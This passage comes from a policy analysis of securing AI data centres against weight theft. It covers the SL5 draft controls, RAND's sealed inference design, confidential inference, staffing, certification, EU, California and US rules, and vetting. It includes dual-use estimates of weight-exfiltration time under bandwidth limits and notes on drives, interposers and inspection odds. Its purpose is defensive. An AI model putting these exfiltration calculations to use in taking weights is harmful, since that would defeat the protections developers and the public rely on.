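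Enclaves would run only software that the developer had tested and signed, and nobody could write and run code interactively inside one. An insider who controlled the host could still try to combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, they might use one operation to copy some weights to a working area and another to export whatever was in that area. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the accelerator's firmware allow only approved sequences of operations. Another option is to merge several operations into one larger program and check that it can't leak data.

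These controls address the hardware attacks of 2025 more directly than any rule about buildings does, but the draft calls for features that current commercial accelerators don't fully provide. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC showed how an accelerator could work without trusting the host processor, but chip makers need years to turn such features into products. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. They want buyers to negotiate while a chip is still being designed, and to test a sample of the finished chips before accepting delivery.

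The developer would still have to trust the chip maker, where a corrupt employee could affect many sites at once.

### A limit on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most of the data that has to leave an enclave. The draft therefore calls for hardware at the enclave's boundary that limits how fast data can leave. The limit would hold even if an attacker had taken over the software undetected. Version 0.1 doesn't set a figure, because the right one depends on the threat and the size of the model.

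If the limit were 1 megabit per second, sending out the trillion-weight model's two terabytes (16 trillion bits) would take about 185 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. A thief who could run code inside the enclave might first compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and finish in about 46 days. The rule that enclaves run only signed code should make this compression harder.

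At roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a one-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 AI research agents each producing 50 tokens a second. The developer could save more capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning or summarising results before they leave the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest.

A popular chatbot would need far more bandwidth. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 users would take 160 megabits per second. At that speed, a thief could copy out the two-terabyte model in about 28 hours. A strict limit therefore suits a model used inside the company much better than one that serves the public.

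The limit doesn't stop someone from filling a drive in half an hour and carrying it out. The draft also gives people a regular reason to carry drives, because any transfer over the limit from an enclave must go on encrypted physical media. A guard can check that a drive is authorised to leave, but can't see what is on it.

Controls on exits and storage media therefore matter as much as the limit. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" on these transfers, but version 0.1 includes no controls from the storage-media section of NIST's catalogue, though a later version may add them. In the meantime, an operator could disable unused ports, number every drive, require two people to record each drive that enters or leaves, and destroy failed drives inside the Red Zone. The people who carry drives should not also hold the keys. Exit searches like Microsoft's would make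 it harder to take out an unrecorded drive.

### RAND's sealed data centre

RAND's secure inference data centres are also meant to reach SL5, but only for running finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. For example, a diode that brings requests in can't be used to send weights out. The design also uses mathematical proofs (formal methods) that a component or a set of communication rules behaves as specified.

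Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young describe a similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps an AI data centre has to carry out, and removed every step and feature they could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. It works intermittently, and its users have to accept delays.

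Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Their view challenges the SL5 draft, which is meant to protect a busy research organisation with changing software and many staff. Their approach also deals with insiders more simply, because a building with almost no technicians has few people to bribe. But someone still has to repair the machines, and the slides don't cover who would do it or how often.

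This design is poorly suited to training because researchers change their software and data as they learn what works, and the machines need frequent repair. A government office that can wait for an answer may accept fixed software and intermittent service, but a developer training its next model probably could not.

### Keeping weights from a cloud operator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, proposes a less drastic approach. It describes how a developer could run a finished model on an outside provider's servers, with the provider's normal staff in place, while hiding the weights, the users' requests, or both from the provider.

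The weights arrive encrypted, and only a trusted execution environment (TEE) that passes attestation gets the key. In one version, the host passes the encrypted weights to the accelerator, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. In another, a TEE on the host decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The first version is close to what the SL5 draft requires. The second still relies on the host processor, so it is vulnerable to attacks on host memory.

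Even if the encryption works, the provider's administrative tools may let staff shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. They suggest restricting access to these tools as well.

They also depend on the provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's signing keys. TEE.fail undermined that guarantee four months later. RAND's 2024 report had recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 only if it was protected against physical attacks, and current host processors don't meet that condition.

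For dangerous models that need SL4 or higher, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a developer might hide the weights from its own staff too, starting when training begins. This would help with insiders at the developer, whom the provider's controls can't stop. But their design explicitly excludes training, backups and the links between accelerators.

Those omissions include much of what makes training hard to protect. A system that runs a finished model mostly reads fixed weights with approved software, but a training system continually changes the weights, writes checkpoints to storage, and sends data between thousands of accelerators. Each of these steps would need its own protection.

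The three proposals trust different people and restrict the developer in different ways:

| | Thiergart and colleagues | RAND's inference centre | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models for a few critical users | Running finished models on a provider's servers |
| People on site | Highly vetted staff in pairs, who escort everyone else | Restricted access | The provider's normal staff |
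| What keeps weights from them | Accelerators that exclude the host, signed code, limited outgoing data | Separate parts, one-way links, fixed software | TEEs and keys that the service releases only after a check |
| Main obstacle to large-scale training | Suitable chips may not be ready, and each enclave must fit on one site | Limited connections and fixed software | The design leaves out training and links between accelerators |

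### Repairs and staffing

The most obvious practical objection to the SL5 draft is that it could delay repairs. Large clusters break constantly, and if every repair needs a vetted pair or an escort, expensive machines will stand idle while staff wait for each other. Neither Thiergart and colleagues nor RAND's summary of its design estimates the cost of these delays.

The capacity lost when security rules delay repairs depends on how many accelerators each fault stops. As a rough calculation, suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators and 5 per cent of them need a repair each year, or about 14 a day. If the rules delay each repair by a day and only the faulty accelerator stops working, the cluster loses about 0.014 per cent of its capacity. If each fault stops a whole rack of 72 accelerators, it loses about 1 per cent, which is $300 million of idle equipment on a cluster that cost $30 billion.

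Operators could reduce the loss from delayed repairs by keeping spare racks running and repairing broken ones in batches. Batching would also reduce the number of visits, giving an insider fewer chances to act. A day's delay is therefore acceptable for a developer that considers its model a target for states, but it would be harder to justify at a site that serves an older model.

Finding the people may be harder. On the Uptime Institute's figures, keeping four pairs on duty around the clock would take 40 to 48 employees, almost as many as work in an ordinary data-centre building. All of them would need the strictest vetting to work without escorts. If a quarter left each year, the operator would have to find and clear 10 to 12 replacements, in an industry that already struggles to fill posts. Close monitoring, and restrictions that continue after the job ends, could put some candidates off.

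Not everyone on site needs SenL-5. The labour shortage is worst among electrical workers and junior operations staff, and a good layout would put much of the electrical equipment outside the Red Zone. The operator could then reserve its most trusted people for work on open servers and storage media. Electricians would not need access to the weights, though they would still need supervision to prevent sabotage.

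### Training on several sites

The draft requires each weight enclave to fit within a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. These rules conflict with any plan to train one model across several data centres, because the chips training a model normally have to exchange results constantly.

For the trillion-weight model, one full set of adjustments at two bytes per weight is another two terabytes. Sending it through the 1-megabit limit would take 185 days, so it would have to travel on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues mention possibly exchanging results by drive once a day for some kinds of training, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that distributed training might not be feasible under their rules.

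The draft also leaves open whether a long-distance connection could ever be safe enough against the most capable states. It requires other traffic between sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. If further work showed that this was secure enough for enclaves too, a later version could relax the rule for enclaves.

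A developer could avoid the problem by training on one very large campus. That makes physical security simpler, but the whole training run then depends on one power supply and one set of staff.

### Private vetting and self-certification

A company can copy the government's questionnaire but can't check the answers as well. The draft relies on information that private companies can lawfully obtain. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the most capable states, and think developers may need the government's help. According to RAND, applicants for a clearance in the United States must need access to classified information and have a government agency as sponsor, so a technician who never handles such information can't simply apply.

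Privacy law may also limit the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as places where it might not be feasible. The California exception matters because many leading developers have their main offices there. Thiergart and colleagues also haven't worked out equivalent checks for people who are not US citizens.

The proposed controls are mainly meant to reduce reliance on vetting. Two-person rules, split keys and limits on outgoing data protect against the corrupt insiders that screening will sometimes miss. This is sensible, because people with government clearances have also betrayed their employers. Better screening would still help, because these other controls work best when two corrupt people are unlikely to be on the same shift.

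Certification has a similar weakness. A government normally approves the intelligence community's secure rooms, but the SL5 draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager. Either could face pressure to approve a building the company urgently needs. At a rented site, the manager might work for the executive who, in Habryka's scenario, orders the theft. Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

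Self-certification lets companies begin without waiting for a new government programme, and an experienced security manager may know the site better than a visiting inspector. These are good reasons to use it for early trials, but they give customers little reason to believe a provider that declares itself secure.

### Costs and pilot projects

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, gives the only overall cost estimate in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US government programme. He writes that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars, but he doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the chips and buildings, so the estimate doesn't show how much SL5 would add. Much of the money could be what a developer would spend anyway, since the first phase of Stargate UAE costs $30 billion without meeting SL5.

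Nevo wants the Defense or Energy Department to begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These sites could test individual controls, train staff and serve government customers. They could also host a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed much better protection. The government would own the later full-scale sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

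RAND says its inference design needs only proven technology and could be built now. In 2024 it judged SL5 unachievable, but that judgement covered a developer's work in general, while the new design gives up training, flexible software and most connections. In August 2026 RAND recommended that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototypes, so its claim has not yet been tested in an actual building.

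The SL5 Task Force also plans prototypes. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, one of the draft's authors is leading a data-centre project. No one has published results from a working SL5 site, for either training or running models. A pilot could provide the missing figures on repair delays, staffing and false alarms, and show whether technicians follow the two-person rule on night shifts.

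The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, the kind of system they most want to protect. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without a change of course, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone achieves SL5. Developers that wait for ideal accelerators would therefore have to rely on other controls in the meantime, such as working in pairs on open servers, searching people at exits and destroying failed drives on site, none of which needs a new chip or a new building.

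## Who would set the standard and check it

Working in pairs and searching people at exits protect a developer only if the provider always does both at every site. A developer that rents its machines has few ways to check, because the provider holds the footage and logs and has usually promised its other customers to keep outsiders away from their servers. Letting every customer inspect the data hall at will would regularly bring outsiders into it.

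*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, calls this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". The model's owner needs to protect its weights on the operator's machines, the operator has to protect those machines from its tenants' code, and the model's users want their data to stay private. Companies usually handle this kind of distrust by paying for an outside inspection.

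### What an ordinary certificate covers

Cloud customers mostly rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. US agencies use SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. Assessors can check a provider against SP 800-53, although it isn't a certificate.

| | Staff | Premises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Hiring competent people, often including background checks, and ending leavers' access | Entry for authorised people only | An accounting firm that the provider hires |
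| ISO/IEC 27001 | Screening, confidentiality terms, duties that continue after the job ends | Secure areas, monitoring, storage media, repairs, disposal | A certification body, with yearly visits during a three-year certificate |
| SP 800-53 | Screening, rules for outside firms' staff, qualified supervision of unauthorised repair workers | Entry checks, visitor records, monitoring, an optional control on stray signals | For cloud services that federal agencies use, usually an independent assessor |

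These checks have some value against insiders. For example, an auditor can confirm that badges no longer work for a sample of former employees, which is important in an industry with high turnover.

The provider largely chooses the controls it is audited against. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether the controls that the provider describes meet general criteria and, in the more thorough type of report, whether they worked over several months. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company leave out a control if it can justify doing so. Neither requires a second person to be present when someone opens a server, so a provider can pass both while letting technicians work alone.

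A provider's SOC 2 report may leave out the controls of its suppliers, including those of a landlord that employs the guards at a leased building. The developer would then need the landlord's report as well, and might not know that it exists.

None of the three requires anyone to try to extract a model from a running rack.

Advice for AI companies can have the same gap. In its baseline list of controls, RAND puts guards, cameras and the tracking of discarded hardware under computing on a company's own premises. For cloud computing, it lists firewalls, login rules and network monitoring instead. A cloud customer can't post a guard in Amazon's building, but it could ask who does, which the list doesn't suggest.

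### Where the old standards stop fitting

In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveyed these three documents and several others, including NIST's general cybersecurity framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. It looked for places where an AI training cluster breaks the documents' assumptions about how a system is laid out, where defenders can enforce a rule and what defenders can see. Because the analysis is a study of documents, it can show gaps in the standards but not in what operators do.

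The analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant that train frontier models, on the grounds that each further type of hardware, ownership or use multiplies the problems. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out colocation, shared cloud regions and sites that serve finished models, where developers depend most on other companies' staff.

Its main finding is that the common standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. Ordinary security focuses on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the accelerators, too fast for the usual inspection tools, and in some places there is no point at which to inspect it.

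Existing standards give too little guidance on who may read or alter checkpoints. Management controllers are also a weak point, because an attacker who takes over the system that runs them can spread from one server through the whole cluster. For sites that aren't classified, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray electromagnetic signals (emanations).

The foundation also points out that responding to an incident means losing computing time. If a developer pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 accelerators, pausing a training run for a day to examine a suspicious server would cost $4.8 million. A site manager who has to make that choice at night, based on one odd log entry, will be tempted to let the run continue.

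Its proposed remedy is an overlay, a document that starts from an existing catalogue of controls and states what to add or change for a particular kind of system. This one would start from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. In the meantime, the foundation wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, isolate the management network and prepare for incidents such as weight theft or a corrupted checkpoint. It also wants the industry to agree on names for these incidents. Companies can't compare cases if one records a theft of weights and another records the same kind of incident as a missing drive.

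### A new standard or an overlay

IAPS wants governments to develop a standard specifically for AI data centres. The first phase would set a baseline from current best practice, and later phases would add security levels strong enough to resist capable states. In the United States, NIST would write the standard with the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and industry.

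IAPS makes three other recommendations. Governments should pay for research on neglected defences, for example through two new programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI companies and governments should share information about incidents and near misses. Governments should also find out which data-centre components come from China and move those supply chains elsewhere. None of IAPS's four recommendations is specifically about the people on site, though a standard could include rules for vetting them.

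The two routes are less different than they sound, because the first phase of a new standard could be an overlay. An overlay is quicker to write, and assessors already know the catalogue it builds on. It also helps with insider risk, because SP 800-53 already has controls for outside firms' staff and for supervising repairs. A group starting from scratch might concentrate on chips and networks and overlook workers such as cleaners.

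However, an overlay can't add an inspection point that the hardware lacks. The research money would help here, and a new standard could give chip makers a target. IAPS also expects a recognised standard to be useful outside the data centre, because governments could write it into procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. An overlay could serve the same purposes if it had clear levels and somebody independent awarded them.

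While this argument continues, ETSI, a European standards body, has published a separate specification for AI computing platforms. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* says the specification covers the platform's security functions, components, interfaces and services, so it is mostly about machines and software.

For now, an overlay looks like the better choice for controls on staff and buildings, because those controls already exist and mainly need to be stricter.

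### Duties in Europe and California

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Developers must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has had the power to enforce its rules on them since August 2026.

The code addresses people with physical access to the hardware more directly than most rules do. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it requires developers to admit only necessary personnel to data centres that hold model parameters, and it requires regular inspections of these sites for unauthorised people and devices. Developers must also run background checks on certain employees and contractors.

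The code defines insider threats by access to "sensitive organisational resources", regardless of who employs the person. Its examples include senior managers and industrial spies who have infiltrated their target. This resembles Karnofsky's reading of "insider" in the dispute over Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic used the category to exclude people, while the code uses it to include them. A provider's technician would plausibly count as an insider under the code.

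The code describes outside attackers as having about ten experienced professionals, several months to work, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the target organisation, which is close to RAND's OC3. A team sent by a provider's executive has access to the machines but perhaps none to the developer's organisation, so it doesn't fit neatly with either outside attackers or insiders.

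Only the developer takes on these duties, so it has to pass them by contract to the provider, which has to pass them on to the firm that employs the guards. A provider that has signed the code for its own models has made no promise to the Commission about its customers' models.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires less. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's published safety framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against transfer or modification "by internal or external parties". That wording covers a provider's technician, whether or not the technician counts as an insider. But the developer only has to describe its practices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the developer may redact the description to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and details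 about a rented site could easily qualify.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a national law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. This is a strong objection to SB 53 on physical security, because a developer can accurately describe weak security and still comply.

The law's reporting duty is narrower still. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A technician who copied a model for a rival company would normally cause neither. Even if a terrorist later obtained the copy, the injuries might come a year after the theft, and a report made then would be far less useful than an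 early warning.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A guard who works for a contractor and reports a colleague for opening the wrong server therefore cannot count on this law for protection.

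### American federal standards

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson, open for public comment until 25 September 2026, is an early result. It covers the computing environment, meaning how people access and manage the systems, run models and store data. It leaves the perimeter, building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related project.

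Guo and Tomlinson call insiders a critical risk, and they count contractors, administrators and autonomous AI agents as insiders alongside employees. But the draft doesn't cover how a provider should vet contractors, and private companies can ignore it.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act for 2026, has more force. It orders the Defense Secretary to develop cyber and physical security rules for AI that the department acquires, and to require contractors to follow them. It covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the department, so unlike the EU code and SB 53, it applies directly to some providers.

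It is less certain whether it reaches their staff. The clause on insiders refers to the department's own workforce. But the rules must also deal with theft and tampering, and the strictest level must give protection similar to that of national security systems. That would be hard to achieve without vetting the technicians. The Secretary has to weigh all this against the downsides of slowing AI development. A commercial copy of the same model, in a region the department doesn't use, might get no extra protection.

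Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for putting the rules into effect, only a deadline of 16 June 2026 for updating Congress. CMMC, the department's existing security scheme for contractors, began with the defence act for 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finish. At the same pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031. They may come sooner because Congress wants the department to extend existing schemes rather than start again.

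Outside defence contracts, nobody is clearly in charge of data-centre security, so an operator that suspects a foreign spy among its electricians may not know whom to call. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), data centres have no critical-infrastructure designation of their own, so no federal agency has the job of studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. Both it and *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* discuss the same presidential memorandum, but *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* describes the memorandum as designating data centres a critical part of US infrastructure. The papers may differ partly over whether it is enough to treat data centres as part of a wider sector, such as information technology.

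### Government help with vetting

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The government's help may include personnel vetting, threat intelligence and better physical security for data centres.

The memorandum doesn't limit these partnerships to developers, so a cloud provider or even a guard company could in principle take part. But neither side has to offer or accept any particular kind of help. A provider that found the extra checks slow or expensive could decline, and its customers might not find out.

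Help of this kind raises the question of what the government would screen for. On 12 June, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models altogether.

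The objection to such a bar is that the companies would lose their best people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In another count, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. China is also the main competitor for these people, so a rule intended to protect American models could send their designers to Chinese companies.

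These figures are persuasive about researchers but have little bearing on the technicians, guards and electricians at an American data centre, whose employers mostly hire locally. For those jobs, screening by nationality is a crude test. Hanssen and Montes were American citizens, and people of any nationality can be bribed. Excluding foreign citizens would also shrink the pool of applicants in an industry that already can't fill its posts, and it makes no sense at a site in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia.

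Just Security proposes instead that checks match each person's level of access. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with official lists. Those who use unreleased models would also have their foreign contacts, travel and financial ties reviewed, and the few who could move raw weights would face something like a security clearance investigation. A technician who can open a server loaded with weights arguably belongs in the last group, although the proposal is about the developer's staff.

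California law complicates the deeper checks. An employer that hires another firm to investigate an applicant must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A witness told the US Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns. Government vetting could avoid the conflict if the agency kept the evidence and gave the company only a recommendation. But rejected applicants would then be unable to correct mistakes, a serious problem for someone whose only suspicious contact is a cousin in Shanghai. Many large training sites are outside California, so the law is a bigger obstacle to vetting researchers than technicians.

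### Ways to check a host

Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while AI systems change constantly, and they want automatic, continuous records of data and administrative access. They also recommend "verification-by-design", which means building the monitoring in from the start and showing users the results. This would shorten the time a bad practice could go unnoticed, but it wouldn't help much against the provider's own management if the provider ran the sensors, stored the records and chose what to show.

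If the contract required the provider to share its repair records and door logs, the developer could compare them with its own outage records and ask about any outage without a matching repair, or any rack opened without a matching fault. To hide a visit, the provider would have to invent a repair that fits the developer's records, which the provider doesn't control.

The contract could also require the provider to screen subcontractors' staff, keep camera footage longer than the 90 days in RAND's baseline list, and report any unauthorised access within a day. A company that rents a whole campus can insist on these terms, but a small developer with a few racks usually has to accept the provider's standard ones.

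Inspectors could look for planted devices by opening racks at random. If they opened 50 of a site's 1,000 racks and only one rack held a hidden interposer, they would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If 20 racks did, the chance of finding at least one would be about 64 per cent. Random inspection therefore works better against widespread tampering than against a single device, but a single device may be enough to steal a key. Inspectors would do better to start with recently repaired racks. They would also need an escort, because unsupervised access to the racks would itself be a security risk.

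A data centre provider can fire an auditor it pays, and inspectors employed by an AI developer would see other customers' equipment. A government inspector avoids both problems, but RAND, which studied US security compliance schemes and interviewed experts, warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. RAND also questions whether self-regulation is adequate. An independent assessor licensed by the government would be a reasonable compromise, provided the provider couldn't choose a lenient one.

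Incident reports would show whether any of these checks work. IAPS wants the Department of Homeland Security to include AI data centres in its rules under CIRCIA, a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. If that fails, IAPS suggests voluntary sharing, with mandatory reports from companies that sell to the government. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposes a defence department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

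Reporting near misses may be the most useful part of IAPS's proposal. A guard who finds an unrecorded drive in a technician's bag has prevented a theft, but the same contractor may employ people at ten other sites. Those sites will only know to check the contractor's staff if they hear about the drive. The duty to report should fall on the provider as well as the developer, because the provider employs the guard who found the drive.
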